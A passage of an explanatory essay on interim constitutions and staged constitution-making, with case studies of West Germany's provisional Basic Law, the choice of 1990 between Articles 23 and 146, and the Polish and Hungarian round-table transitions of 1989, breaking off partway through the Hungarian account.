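# Interim constitutions and two-stage constitution-making

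## What an interim constitution is and why founders settle in two stages

An interim constitution is a supreme law that applies until a planned final constitution replaces it. Countries usually adopt one after a dictatorship falls or a civil war ends, when somebody has to govern at once but nobody yet has the standing to write permanent rules. South Africa had one from 1994 to 1997, while an elected assembly wrote its successor, and Nepal had one from 2007 to 2015. The founding then has two stages. First, a small and often unelected group agrees on a provisional settlement. Then a different body writes the final text. This is usually a constituent assembly, which is normally elected and has the task of writing a constitution.

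The US constitution of 1787 was the second one the former colonies had lived under, and the delegates who wrote it had learned a good deal from governing under the first. The legal scholar Vicki Jackson points out in *What's in a Name?* that Philadelphia is therefore a poor example of a founding in which a single convention writes permanent rules, though many people take it as the model. Deliberately planned stages are more recent and became common only after the Cold War, as wars within states replaced wars between them. Enemies who had to share a country wanted an agreement that had the force of law but left them time to keep bargaining.

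The most useful definition for sorting the cases comes from *Interim Constitutions* (2015), Kimana Zulueta-Fülscher's policy paper for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports democracy. She defines an interim constitution as a "constituent instrument that asserts its legal supremacy for a certain period of ..." pending the enactment of a planned final constitution. "Constituent" means that the text sets up the organs of government for the transition. The text must also claim to be the highest law, have a time limit, and provide for the process that will produce its successor. By a "final" constitution she means only one that its makers intend to last indefinitely.

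An earlier version of this definition also required a major legal rupture with the old order. Zulueta-Fülscher and her colleagues dropped that condition. It would have wrongly excluded Poland, which changed its regime after 1989 by amending its existing constitution. The text's title does not matter either. Poland's interim text was called the "Small Constitution", Ethiopia's a "Charter", and Iraq's a "Law of Administration".

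### Peace agreements, interim arrangements and provisional labels

A peace agreement is a contract between people who have been fighting. It holds for as long as they consent to it or an outside guarantor makes them comply. Zulueta-Fülscher argues that nobody can enforce one as law inside a single state unless all the parties accept the courts, the army can impose it, or the agreement itself becomes supreme law and therefore a constitutional text. Interim constitutions also differ from peace agreements in content. She compared thirty interim constitutions with a database of some 750 peace-agreement documents. Every interim constitution set up transitional institutions, compared with one in seven of the peace agreements. Two-thirds of the interim constitutions had an amendment procedure, which almost no peace agreement did. She coded the thirty herself, so the two sets may not match exactly.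 The boundary is blurred in practice. Rwanda's Arusha Accords of 1993 were a peace agreement that became an interim constitution, and Nepal's negotiators annexed parts of their peace agreement to the interim constitution to keep the agreement in force.

An interim arrangement is looser than either, because it is a temporary political deal without legal supremacy of its own. Bangladesh shows the problems this can cause. Abebe, Hickey and colleagues recount in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building* how student leaders, opposition parties and the army agreed on an interim government after Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in August 2024. The existing constitution did not provide for such a government, so the interim government's council approved an ordinance to legalise itself. Most of the parties then negotiated a charter of reforms, which was not legally binding, and 68 percent of voters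 endorsed it in a referendum in February 2026. On the same day, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. It has since refused to let its members join the assembly that was to carry out the reforms, arguing that the constitution would need to be amended first.

A full constitution that is provisional only in name is also different from an interim constitution, and the name can mislead. Jackson notes that Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for most of his time in power under an "interim" instrument. The West German drafters of 1949 avoided the word "constitution" to stress that their text was temporary, but it became permanent. Syria's Constitutional Declaration of March 2025 is a borderline case. It is meant to govern a five-year transition, but Abebe and colleagues find no road map towards a final constitution in it, so it does poorly on the third test.

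### Reasons for splitting the settlement

New constitutions almost always follow a crisis. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the political theorist Jon Elster could name few exceptions, the clearest being Sweden in 1974. Jackson argues that the emergency that pushes people to write a constitution also deprives them of the calm they need to write a good one, so they are unlikely to produce a lasting text in one attempt. Splitting the work into two stages lets them deal with the emergency first.

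When a regime collapses, the negotiators are those with guns, offices or an organised following, and a permanent constitution written by them would bind millions who had no say. An interim constitution is also easier to justify, then, because it is temporary. Palestine's current drafting effort follows this reasoning. The committee of seventeen that President Mahmoud Abbas appointed in August 2025 chose to write an interim constitution because it was working under war and occupation, before Palestinians had effective sovereignty. Zulueta-Fülscher advises negotiators to settle only what they need to bind the parties, and to leave alone whatever would alienate absent groups.

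Elections would supply the missing mandate, but somebody has to write the rules for them before anyone has won. Zulueta-Fülscher calls this the "chicken-and-egg" problem. An interim constitution can solve it by fixing just enough law to hold a fair vote, after which the winners write the rest. The political theorist Andrew Arato's *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes* (2014) gives India as an example of the opposite order, with the vote before the talks. The elections of 1946, held under colonial rules, produced overwhelming victories for two parties, Congress and the Muslim League. They could not agree on the nature of the state, and partition followed. Arato suspects that talks before the vote, with more parties involved, might have ended differently. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible that an election can exclude the smaller groups who might have brokered a deal.

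Lack of trust is another reason founders settle in two stages. Constitutions are deliberately hard to change, and Jackson observes that people who expect to lose by one therefore stay away or block compromises. A minority that distrusts the courts will take little comfort from a list of rights. They risk less by accepting a text that will lapse in a few years. But the stakes can still be high, because an interim constitution may fix the procedure for everything that follows, and its provisions tend to survive. Zulueta-Fülscher found that the form of the state (monarchy or republic, unitary or federal) and the choice between a presidential and a parliamentary government rarely change between the interim text and its successor, a tendency constitutional lawyers call stickiness. Negotiators who know this have good reason to fight over the interim text as hard as they would over a final one.

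The most contested reason for settling in two stages is that delay makes agreement easier. Those who favour delay say that enmities cool, habits of bargaining form, and questions that would have wrecked the first talks become manageable. Poland put off its disputes over church and state, including abortion, and had a complete constitution by 1997. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional theorist whose argument Jackson reports, holds that delay wastes the one good opportunity. He thinks the victors are most united and public-spirited at the moment of change, when they still know what they are against and have not yet become comfortable in office. Arato favours stages but also warns that disagreements may harden with time, as they did in Israel, which postponed a full constitution after its founding and still has none. Jackson mentions Czechoslovakia, where the lack of a quick new constitution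 arguably gave Slovak politicians time to conclude that they would do better with a country of their own.

Counting cases does not settle the matter, since each side can find some that support it. Jackson remarks that groups hold out when they expect to be stronger later because of birth rates, migration or help from abroad, which may explain why the cases differ. Delay probably helps where no side expects to grow stronger and does harm where one does.

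### Upstream and downstream constraints

If founders split the work between two groups, the first will want to bind the second. Elster distinguishes two kinds of limits on an assembly. Its creators impose upstream constraints before it begins to deliberate. Downstream constraints come from whoever must approve the text afterwards, because drafters who know what the approving body wants cannot stray too far from it.

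An assembly usually has two creators, the authority that convenes it and those who select its members, and both may give it instructions. In 1787 the Continental Congress convened the Federal Convention in Philadelphia, and every state legislature but one chose delegates. Congress told the delegates to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, the existing agreement among the states. The delegates broke their instructions in three ways. They wrote an entirely new constitution, they sent it for ratification to specially elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, and they required the approval of only nine states instead of all of them. According to *Constituent Assemblies*, by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, the second breach mattered most. The new constitution would take power away from the state legislatures, so they were very unlikely to approve it.

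Something similar happened in Paris two years later, after Louis XVI convened the Estates-General and the three estates (clergy, nobility and commoners) elected its members. Many members arrived with instructions from their constituents to keep voting by estate, which would have let the clergy and nobles outvote the commoners two to one, and to give the king an absolute veto over laws. The assembly ignored both instructions. Elster concludes that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint". He thinks the outcome was to be expected, because people call an assembly when the old regime has failed, and the assembly then has little reason to take orders from it. The two kinds of limit are also less separate than they look. The convening authority normally decides who will ratify, but an assembly that can ignore its upstream instructions can also choose a friendlier ratifier, as the Philadelphia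 convention did.

Some assemblies do obey the limits set for them. The Delaware delegates came to Philadelphia with orders, which they had requested, to insist on an equal vote for every state. They held to those orders, which arguably forced the large states to accept equal numbers of senators. Elster and colleagues also cite the Norwegian framers of 1814, who followed the procedure laid down by the prince-regent, and Argentina in 1994, where a law based on a pact between government and opposition limited what the drafters could change. In Delaware and Argentina at least, the limits held because people with power in the second stage wanted them to. Those people had either agreed to the limits or gained bargaining power from them.

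Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël (2025), in *The Impact of Guiding Principles on Constitution Making*, distinguish procedural principles, which govern how an assembly works, from guiding principles, which restrict what the new constitution may contain. Guiding principles can reassure minorities before an election that will leave them outvoted. Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël warn that imposing guiding principles from above is likely to lead to a boycott or a loss of legitimacy.

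### The sovereign assembly and Arato's alternative

Assemblies that disobey the limits set for them can appeal to the theory of the Abbé Sieyès, a leading thinker of the French Revolution, who held that nobody can bind the power that makes constitutions. The new constitution would regulate any body that tried to do so, and that body would therefore be judge in its own case. In the twentieth century the German jurist Carl Schmitt made this unlimited power the centre of his constitutional theory. The result is the sovereign constituent assembly, a single body that sits once, speaks for the whole people and recognises no law above itself.

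Andrew Arato objects that "the people" can never assemble as a whole. Some part of it always ends up speaking for the rest, which can easily lead to a dictatorship in the people's name. His alternative, post-sovereign constitution-making, is a staged founding in which no single body claims to speak for the whole people. *The politics of founding in focus* (Tekin, 2018), a review of Arato's book on the subject, sets out the steps. First, the old regime and its opposition, neither of them elected for the purpose, negotiate an interim constitution at a round table. Free elections then produce a democratic assembly, which drafts the final constitution in consultation with the public and within the provisions of the interim text. *Conventions, Constituent Assemblies, and Round Tables* (Arato, 2012) lists seven countries that used such negotiations: Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany,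 Bulgaria, South Africa and Nepal.

Each step makes up for a weakness in another. The parties at the round table admit that they have no mandate, so they write only a provisional text. The elected assembly has a mandate, and voters can believe in it because no one side wrote the election rules. Law also governs the whole process. Reformers often use the old constitution's amendment clause to bring in the interim one, even though the old rulers never took their own constitution seriously. Tekin reports Arato's answer to the charge that this continuity is a fiction: even a fictional continuity helps people know what to expect from one another at a dangerous time. The interim constitution also makes the provisional government subject to law, and a constitutional court oversees it.

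Arato also offers a partial answer to Sieyès. Before the first free election, no party knows how strong it or its rivals are, so each has reason to choose rules it could live with as a loser. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. If that is right, the negotiators are like judges who cannot yet identify the parties to the case. The comparison fits South Africa less well, because its white rulers knew, as Jackson remarks, that they could be outvoted in any democracy. They bargained accordingly, and for them the limits on the later assembly were more like insurance.

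Arato compares Venezuela's 1999 assembly with Colombia's 1991 assembly to show what goes wrong without the first stage. In Venezuela, the president set the rules and included the electoral system in a referendum question. His supporters won an enormous majority, and the assembly stripped Congress of its powers in defiance of the Supreme Court, then wrote a constitution with a very strong presidency. Colombia's assembly mostly kept to its rules, even though the Supreme Court had declared it sovereign. It did dissolve Congress early, but with the president's agreement. Arato attributes the difference to Colombia's unusually proportional electoral system, which President Gaviria had negotiated with the main parties and which left no one able to take over. The cases support his argument for negotiating first, but they also suggest that the balance of forces inside an assembly can matter more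 than its legal powers.

He does not claim that every country can follow the model. An old elite that feels secure will offer small reforms, and a revolutionary movement that can seize power will generally do so. The full sequence becomes likely only when the old rulers can no longer govern and their opponents cannot yet govern either. It also requires neither "too little" nor "too much" time.

### Five questions for each case

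Much in these arguments depends on particulars that differ from country to country. Five questions pick them out.

1. Who wrote the first text? It may be a broad round table, a foreign occupier, an army council or a committee that a victorious leader has appointed. The wider the group, the harder it is for anyone to dismiss the interim rules later as the work of an enemy.

2. What did it bind? Some interim texts fix only a procedure and a timetable, while others also dictate content. Zulueta-Fülscher recommends a thin text where fighting continues and the public cannot take part, but a thin text may also leave the interim government with too few restraints and citizens with too few rights.

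3. Who wrote the second? The electoral system decides whether one party can write the final constitution alone. It matters, too, whether the assembly doubles as the ordinary parliament. Elster expects such bodies to write generous powers for themselves into the constitution, and he found the pattern in much of Eastern Europe.

4. Who could enforce the limits? The enforcer may be a court, a foreign guarantor or a rival party strong enough to walk out. A court needs trust to do the job, and on a question of substance it can make matters worse by picking a winner where the parties needed a compromise.

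5. What was the default rule, meaning what applied if the assembly missed its deadline or its text failed? Founders can provide for a new election or a lower voting threshold. They can also write a sunset clause, under which a provision ends on a set date unless someone renews it. If they provide nothing, the interim constitution usually just continues. A default has its uses. Elster and colleagues point out that an assembly can afford to demand a two-thirds majority for a new constitution when another one is in force to fall back on. But it also means that whoever does well under the interim text can gain by letting the deadline pass. Extensions have a cost of their own, as William Underwood warns in a review for International IDEA: the public may conclude that the government never meant to finish the transition.

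## West Germany: the provisional Basic Law that became permanent

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is the best-known provisional constitution that was never replaced. Its drafters meant it to serve until Germans on both sides of the Cold War border could write a constitution together. When the chance came in 1990, the two German governments extended the Basic Law to the East instead, and it is still Germany's constitution.

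### The Frankfurt Documents and the premiers' reply

By early 1948 the United States, Britain and France had stopped cooperating with the Soviet Union in occupied Germany and were planning a state in their three zones. On 1 July, a week after the Soviet Union began to blockade Berlin, their military governors met the premiers of the western states in Frankfurt and handed them three papers, now known as the Frankfurt Documents.

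The first paper, available as *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone* in the online archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), set upstream constraints. The premiers were to convene a constituent assembly by 1 September to write a democratic constitution of a "federal type" with guarantees of individual rights. The paper also set downstream constraints. The governors would check the draft against their principles, and the voters of each state would then decide on it in a referendum. Once two-thirds of the states had approved the constitution, it would bind them all. In the third paper the governors listed the powers they meant to keep, including foreign relations, disarmament, a veto over constitutional amendments and the right to take back full control in an emergency.

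The premiers wanted the state but feared that a proper constitution for the West would make the division of Germany final. Meeting at Koblenz a week later, they accepted the task but changed its terms. According to GHDI's *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents*, they postponed a constitution and a national assembly until "a solution for all of Germany is possible" and Germany had regained enough sovereignty. Meanwhile, the state parliaments would choose a "Parliamentary Council" to draft a "basic law" (*Grundgesetz*) for the western zones.

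They also wanted the state parliaments to approve the text without a referendum. GHDI's *U.S. Delegation Minutes of the Meeting between the Western Military Governors* record the reasons they gave the governors on 26 July. Karl Arnold, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, expected the Communists to campaign against the text as imposed by the Allies, turning the referendum into a vote on the occupation. Under the two-thirds rule, four of the eleven states could have blocked it. Max Brauer, the mayor of Hamburg, added that if direct voting was a matter of principle, the Allies should have let voters elect the assembly too.

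The fear of losing the vote may have been exaggerated. Stefan Kadelbach's *The Frankfurt Documents* cites a survey from that summer in which about 95 percent of respondents preferred a free West Germany to life under communist rule. But these respondents could still have disliked a particular text or chosen not to vote.

The governors accepted the name. The premiers gave way on the referendum, agreeing to hold one if the Allied governments insisted. It was never needed, because the Parliamentary Council wrote approval by the state parliaments into its draft and the governors let it stand. Elster explains that the Communist coup in Prague in February 1948 gave the Germans more room to negotiate by changing what the Allies feared most. The framers could argue that a referendum would help Communist propaganda and that too weak a central government would be vulnerable to a takeover. They also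 played the Allies off against one another, knowing that Britain wanted to stop paying for the occupation.

He counts this as a case of an assembly beating the authority that convened it. That is right about procedure and some of the detail, but on the main points the Allies got what they had asked for: democracy, federalism and basic rights. Kadelbach stresses that these demands were not negotiable, but also notes that nobody in the Council wanted a centralised state. The Allies' most important constraints held largely because most of the Germans who had to obey them agreed with them.

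### The Parliamentary Council and Bavaria's refusal

A committee of experts prepared a draft in August 1948 at Herrenchiemsee, in Bavaria. The state parliaments then sent 65 members to the Parliamentary Council in Bonn. By the Bundestag's count, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), together had 27 seats, as did the Social Democrats. The liberal Free Democrats had five, and three small parties, including the Communists, had two each. Berlin sent five more delegates, who could speak but not vote. Neither large bloc could reach a majority even with the Free Democrats on its side, so the two had to compromise.

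The Allies intervened twice during the Council's work, both times over federalism. The Americans thought the federation's power to legislate was too broad. Kadelbach says they were reasoning from their own system, in which the government that makes a law also administers it, whereas the German states carry out most federal laws. The French wanted the federation to depend on the states for money. The Social Democrats refused to yield, probably with the support of Britain's Labour government, and the Council changed little.

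On 8 May 1949, four years to the day after Germany's surrender, the Council adopted the Basic Law by 53 votes to 12. Six of the eight CSU delegates voted against it, along with the Communists and two other small parties. The military governors approved it four days later, with reservations that subjected the federation's powers to an occupation statute and barred it from governing Berlin.

Ten state parliaments then approved the text. Bavaria's rejected it by 101 votes to 63, mainly because the majority thought the states had lost too much power. In a second resolution, it accepted that the Basic Law would be valid in Bavaria if two-thirds of the states ratified it. The two-thirds rule let Bavaria object without blocking the Basic Law or having to stay out of the new federation. If ratification had required unanimity, Bavaria could have held out for concessions, and the other states would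 have had to grant them or start again.

### The preamble, Article 23 and Article 146

The drafters wrote the Basic Law's provisional character into its preamble. In the Allied-approved translation in GHDI's *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany*, the German people in the western states enacted it "to give a new order to political life for a transitional period". They also claimed to have acted for "those Germans to whom participation was denied", mainly the people of the Soviet zone.

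Article 23 listed the states where the Basic Law applied "for the time being" and provided that in other parts of Germany it was "to be put into force on their accession". A territory could therefore join West Germany without a new constitution. The Saar, which France had separated from Germany after the war, joined this way on 1 January 1957. Under Article 146, the last article, the Basic Law would lapse on the day a constitution adopted by "a free decision" of the German people came into force.

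Article 146 set no date for a new constitution, named no body to write it and did not specify the majority it would need. It did not mention reunification, though everybody read it with reunification in mind. By Zulueta-Fülscher's tests, the Basic Law is a doubtful interim constitution because it anticipated its own replacement but set out no process for it. Unless it was replaced, it would remain in force. That may have looked harmless in 1949, when, according to Ralf-Uwe Beck's *Wie souverän sind wir wirklich?* ("How sovereign are we really?", 2026), the framers expected unity within three or four years. Beck speaks for Mehr Demokratie, a group that campaigns for referendums.

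Lawyers also disagreed about what Article 146 meant, and Anna Katharina Mangold's *German Reunification* describes two main readings. Some took it as a rule of procedure for achieving unity. Others thought it recognized the people's power to make constitutions, and concluded that a reunited people would not be bound by the Basic Law. This is Sieyès's old claim, and it mattered in practice because a new assembly could then have dropped even human dignity, democracy and federalism, which Article 79 protects from any amendment.

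### The choice in 1990

The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, and within months the question of how to unify Germany had become urgent. East Germany could accede to the Federal Republic under Article 23 of the Basic Law, or Germans in both states could adopt a new constitution under Article 146.

Supporters of accession argued first that unification had to happen quickly. The East German economy was collapsing, tens of thousands of people were moving west every month, and nobody knew how long the Soviet leadership would tolerate unity. Accession needed only a decision by East Germany's parliament and an agreement on the details. It also left the Federal Republic legally the same state, so its membership of the European Community and NATO continued. Their second argument was that the Basic Law had worked for forty years, and that opening everything to negotiation would put its rights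 and institutions at risk in exchange for an unknown text.

West German intellectuals and the East German civil rights movement argued for a new founding. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote in the newspaper *Die Zeit* in March 1990 that accession would turn unification into an administrative and economic transaction, with the citizens as onlookers. He argued that a referendum under Article 146 would let them decide consciously what kind of state they were forming, and he valued this act of deciding together even if the text came out much the same. Habermas did not think the East had invented a better constitution. As the legal scholar Stephan Jaggi notes, he called the events of 1989 a "catch-up" revolution, in which East Germans sought what the West already had. Jaggi disagrees and argues that the revolution had constitutional aims of its own, which passed into the law of united Germany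 through the Unification Treaty and the constitutions of the new eastern states.

East Germany's Round Table, where the old regime and the opposition had been negotiating since December 1989, produced a draft constitution in April 1990, but it came too late. In the free election of 18 March, an alliance that campaigned for rapid unity had won 48 percent of the vote, while the civil rights groups that had led the protests, running as Alliance 90, had won less than 3 percent. The new parliament did not take up the draft. The election is the best answer to the complaint that nobody asked the East Germans, although they were choosing a party and a timetable and never voted on the Basic Law itself.

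The two governments signed the Unification Treaty on 31 August, and both parliaments approved it by two-thirds majorities. East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October. The treaty removed the word "transitional" from the Basic Law's preamble and repealed Article 23. The repeal also signalled to Poland that no further territory remained to join. Article 146 of the Basic Law stayed in a new form. In Article 5 of the treaty, the two governments recommended that parliament consider within two years which constitutional changes unification required, and whether to hold a referendum.

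A joint commission took up the question in January 1992, with 32 members each from the Bundestag (the elected parliament) and the Bundesrat (which represents the states). Every recommendation needed a two-thirds majority, so the Christian Democrats could block any proposal, and proposals for federal referendums failed to reach that majority. When the commission finished in autumn 1993, it had agreed on a new article on European integration, a state duty to protect the environment, a stronger commitment to equality between women and men, and adjustments to the division of federal and state powers. Parliament had enacted most of this by the end of 1994, when it also added a ban on discrimination against disabled people that had fallen short of two-thirds in the commission. Beck calls accession a shortcut and remarks that promises to review a matter have always had a reputation as second-class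 funerals. The commission's rules support his view, as all its members came from institutions that existed under the Basic Law and it could act only by the Basic Law's own amendment majority, so it was never likely to become a second stage of constitution-making.

### Why the Basic Law lasted

First-stage constitutions tend to persist everywhere, but few have lasted as long as the Basic Law. The simplest explanation is that West Germany did well under it. The country grew rich, changed governments peacefully and became an ally of its former occupiers, who ended the occupation statute in 1955. The Weimar constitution of 1919 lasted fourteen years, although a directly elected assembly wrote it, which gave it a better democratic pedigree than the Basic Law.

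The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, gave people reasons to value the Basic Law itself. Anyone who thinks a public authority has violated their basic rights can complain to the court, and the federal government, the states and the opposition can also bring cases. Even Bavaria, which had refused the Basic Law, came to rely on it. In 1973 its government challenged a treaty with East Germany to defend the aim of German unity, which was the reason the drafters had called the Basic Law provisional. The court upheld the treaty but ruled that no West German government could give up that aim.

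Amendments made many of the changes that a second stage would have made. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Our Constitution*, two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat can change anything outside the protected core. Parliament amended the Basic Law to allow rearmament in the 1950s, add emergency powers in 1968 and restructure federal finances in 1969. Only about half of the 146 articles still have their original wording. Parties that could get most of what they wanted by amendment had little need for a constituent assembly.

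Nobody with the authority to start work on a permanent constitution had much reason to do so, because every such institution owed its powers to the Basic Law and could only lose by reopening it. Before 1990, a permanent constitution for the West alone would also have looked like an acceptance of partition. The provisional label therefore protected the text for forty years, and by the time the reason for the label had gone, West Germans were well used to living under the Basic Law. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but the decisive one in 1990 was that the people with the power to choose preferred the text they knew. Hungary's provisional constitution of 1989 also stayed in force long after its intended term, so a provisional constitution can last without prosperity on the German scale.

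### Whether the missing vote did damage

There is little sign that the lack of a referendum weakened the Basic Law's legitimacy in the West. Kadelbach cites a historical study that traces public attitudes from indifference in the late 1940s, through tolerance in the 1950s and a crisis in the 1960s, to "constitutional patriotism" from the 1980s, meaning loyalty to the constitution's principles instead of to an ethnic nation. He thinks that constitutions have rarely been put to a referendum and that holding one is a poor guide to a constitution's quality. In his view, legitimacy comes from use, above all from elections. Nearly 79 percent of eligible voters took part in the first election, in August 1949.

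The East is harder to judge. Mangold writes that the state people had grown up in disappeared overnight, along with most of the laws that regulated their daily lives, under a treaty too technical for most of them to follow. She writes that unification must have felt like annexation to many of them. She argues that unifying this way at least contributed to the rise of nationalist and far-right politics, and points out that Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest such party, is strongest in the eastern states.

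East Germans also lost huge numbers of jobs in those years, saw westerners take over many leading positions and watched their children move away. A vote on the constitution would have prevented none of that. The eastern states offer a rough test, because some held referendums on their new constitutions in the 1990s and others did not. Voters in Thuringia approved theirs in 1994, while Saxony-Anhalt's parliament adopted one without a referendum. The AfD came first in Thuringia's state election in 2024 and won in Saxony-Anhalt in 2026. The test is weak, because state constitutions matter less to people than a national one, but it doesn't support the idea that a referendum would have made the difference. The missing vote probably did more to shape how East Germans describe their grievance than to cause it.

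### Article 146 today

Article 146 remains in the Basic Law. Under its present wording, the Basic Law "applies to the entire German people" and will lapse on the day "a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect". The Federal Constitutional Court treated the article as still having legal effect in its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, when it held that Germany could join a European federal state only if the people adopted a new constitution, though some lawyers regard the article as a leftover.

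Bodo Ramelow, a Left party politician, has become the most persistent advocate of using Article 146. In 2024, as premier of Thuringia, he called for a vote under the article to mark the Basic Law's 75th anniversary. Aussiedlerbote's *Leaders oppose vote on the Constitutional Framework* reports that the premiers of Brandenburg and Saxony-Anhalt rejected the idea, and that Reiner Haseloff of Saxony-Anhalt said the task was to preserve the Basic Law and keep it alive. Ramelow, now a vice-president of the Bundestag, tried again after the AfD's victory in Saxony-Anhalt. According to Politikexpress' *Bundestagsvizepräsident Bodo Ramelow fordert Antifaschismusklausel im Grundgesetz* (2026), he hopes a vote would create a shared all-German consciousness.

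The AfD also wants popular votes. The AfD-Fraktion's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Demokratie durch Einführung von Volksabstimmungen* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require every amendment to the Basic Law to be approved in a referendum and let a million voters force a vote on amendments of their own. All the other parties in the Bundestag rejected earlier versions of the bill in 2021 and 2023.

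The default rule of 1949 creates a problem for Ramelow's plan. Under Article 146, only a new constitution can end the Basic Law, so it would remain in force even if Germans voted it down. They would then live under a constitution they had just rejected, which is worse than living under one they were never asked about.

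## Poland and Hungary: round-table agreements and provisional constitutions after 1989

In 1989 the communist parties of Poland and Hungary each negotiated an end to their rule in round-table talks, and each country then kept an amended communist constitution for years. Poland completed the second stage in 1997 by adopting a new constitution. Hungary's provisional constitution stayed in force until the end of 2011, when one party replaced it without the consent of any other. In April 2026 a different party won enough seats to replace the constitution on its own, but it has promised to use a different process.

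### Poland's Round Table bargain

By 1988 Poland could not pay its foreign debts, and strikes had broken out twice in one year. The ruling Polish United Workers' Party, led by General Wojciech Jaruzelski, wanted the opposition to share the blame for painful economic reforms. Solidarity, the trade union that Jaruzelski had suppressed under martial law in 1981, wanted to be legal again. It could not overthrow a government backed by the army and Soviet troops, but the government needed its cooperation to make the reforms work. The two sides negotiated from 6 February to 5 April 1989, with Catholic clergy as observers.

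The negotiators agreed to legalise Solidarity and to hold an early election in June, under rules meant to let the opposition into parliament without letting it govern. The ruling party and its allies would get 65 percent of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, regardless of the vote, and anyone else could compete for the rest. They also revived the Senate, an upper house that the communists had abolished after the war, with all 100 seats freely contested. The two houses together would elect a president with the power to veto laws and dissolve parliament, and everybody understood that it would be Jaruzelski.

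The Sejm could overrule the Senate only by a two-thirds majority, and the ruling coalition's guaranteed 65 percent of seats would fall just short. In the joint vote for president, however, the coalition's 299 deputies would outnumber the other 261 members even if Solidarity won every seat it could contest. The guarantee was temporary, since the next parliament, due in four years, would be freely elected. On 7 April the old parliament wrote the new institutions into the 1952 constitution, so the change was legal under the communists' own rules.

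### Why the 65 percent guarantee collapsed

Solidarity won all 161 Sejm seats open to it and 99 of the 100 Senate seats over two rounds of voting in June. The ruling coalition had put 35 leading figures on an unopposed national list for some of its reserved seats, but each needed half of the valid votes, and voters crossed out so many names that only two were elected. The rules had no provision for filling the other 33 seats. Solidarity could have insisted on leaving them empty, but its leaders feared giving hardliners an excuse to abandon the whole agreement, so it agreed to change the rules between the two rounds to let the coalition fill them.

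The coalition got its 65 percent of the seats but still lost the government. The Polish United Workers' Party held only 173 of the 299 reserved seats. The United Peasant Party and the Democratic Party, two small parties that had obeyed it for forty years, held 103, and Catholic groups friendly to the regime held 23. After June the small parties had little reason to keep obeying. On 19 July Jaruzelski won the presidency with one vote more than he needed, only because some Solidarity members stayed away or spoiled their ballots. His interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, then tried to form a government and failed. Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, offered the two small parties a coalition. Together with Solidarity's 161 deputies, they had 264 of the 460 seats. On 24 August the Sejm elected Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist who had advised Solidarity, as prime minister.

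Poland's negotiators had guaranteed seats to the communist-led bloc, but nothing bound its members to stay in it. The communists might still have used force, but Moscow did not object to Mazowiecki as prime minister, and they kept the defence and interior ministries in his government. The party dissolved itself in January 1990, Jaruzelski agreed to leave office early, and Wałęsa won a direct presidential election that December. Chile's outgoing generals, whose guarantees had the army's backing, kept them for much longer.

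### The Small Constitution and the constitution of 1997

The Polish parliament elected in 1989 was badly placed to write a final constitution. Almost two-thirds of the seats in the Sejm had been reserved under the Round Table rules, while the Senate had been freely elected, and the two houses drew up rival drafts. The first fully free parliamentary election, in October 1991, gave the Sejm a democratic mandate but left it fragmented. Under almost pure proportional representation, 29 parties and groups won seats, and the largest had about an eighth of the vote.

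Poland's parliament could at least agree on a procedure for adopting a new constitution. Under a law of April 1992, a committee of 46 deputies and 10 senators would prepare a draft, the two houses sitting together as the National Assembly would adopt it by a two-thirds majority, and the voters would decide in a referendum. Because the country needed clearer rules in the meantime about who governed, the Small Constitution of 17 October 1992 set out the relations between president, government and parliament, and the basis of local government. It repealed the constitution of 1952 but kept some of its chapters in force, including those on rights and the courts, because the parties could not yet agree on new ones.

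Poland's Small Constitution worked unevenly. It required the prime minister to consult the president on the ministers for defence, foreign affairs and the interior, and President Wałęsa treated this as a right to choose them. The resulting disputes helped persuade the drafters of the final constitution to drop the rule and give the president less say over the government. Poland's experience supports one of the better arguments for making a constitution in stages, which is that a country can try out a rule before making it hard to change.

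In Poland's 1993 election, new thresholds kept small parties out of the Sejm, and about a third of all votes went to parties that won no seats, most of them on the right. Former communists and their peasant allies won 303 of the 460 seats. As a result, hardly anyone from the Catholic and nationalist right was among those writing the final constitution. Parliament responded in 1994 by allowing any group of 500,000 citizens to submit a draft, and Solidarity did so. The governing parties also needed partners and reached a compromise with two opposition parties that had grown out of Solidarity. Mazowiecki proposed a preamble that addresses both those who believe in God and those who draw the same values from other sources.

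The National Assembly adopted the constitution on 2 April 1997 by 451 votes to 40. In the referendum on 25 May, 53.45 percent of valid votes were in favour on a turnout of 42.86 percent, so fewer than a quarter of eligible voters approved it. The procedural law set no minimum turnout, and the Supreme Court upheld the result. The right, which had campaigned against the constitution, won the parliamentary election that September and governed under it.

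Poland had an ordinary parliament draft its constitution and then put the text to a referendum. In *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions*, Partlett finds that the more successful post-communist countries generally did the same. The Polish case also shows that a constitution needs little enthusiasm at the start. It needed an opposition that could expect to win under its rules, and within months the right could expect that.

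### Hungary's National Round Table

Hungary's talks opened on 13 June 1989, nine days after the first round of the Polish election. The opposition groups had formed an alliance in March so that the government could not deal with them one at a time. They faced the ruling Hungarian Socialist Workers' Party and a third side made up of trade unions and other official organisations. The final agreement reserved no parliamentary seats. Reformers were gaining control of the ruling party, and they thought it could do well in a free election.

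On 18 September most of the participants signed an agreement on six bills, including a rewritten constitution and a new election law. The Alliance of Free Democrats and Fidesz, then a party of young liberals, refused to sign but did not block the agreement. They objected to electing the president before parliament, because the favourite was Imre Pozsgay, a well-known communist reformer. They collected signatures for a referendum, and on 26 November voters postponed the presidential election by a margin of about 6,000 votes out of more than four million. After the free election of 1990, parliament chose the president, who had little power.

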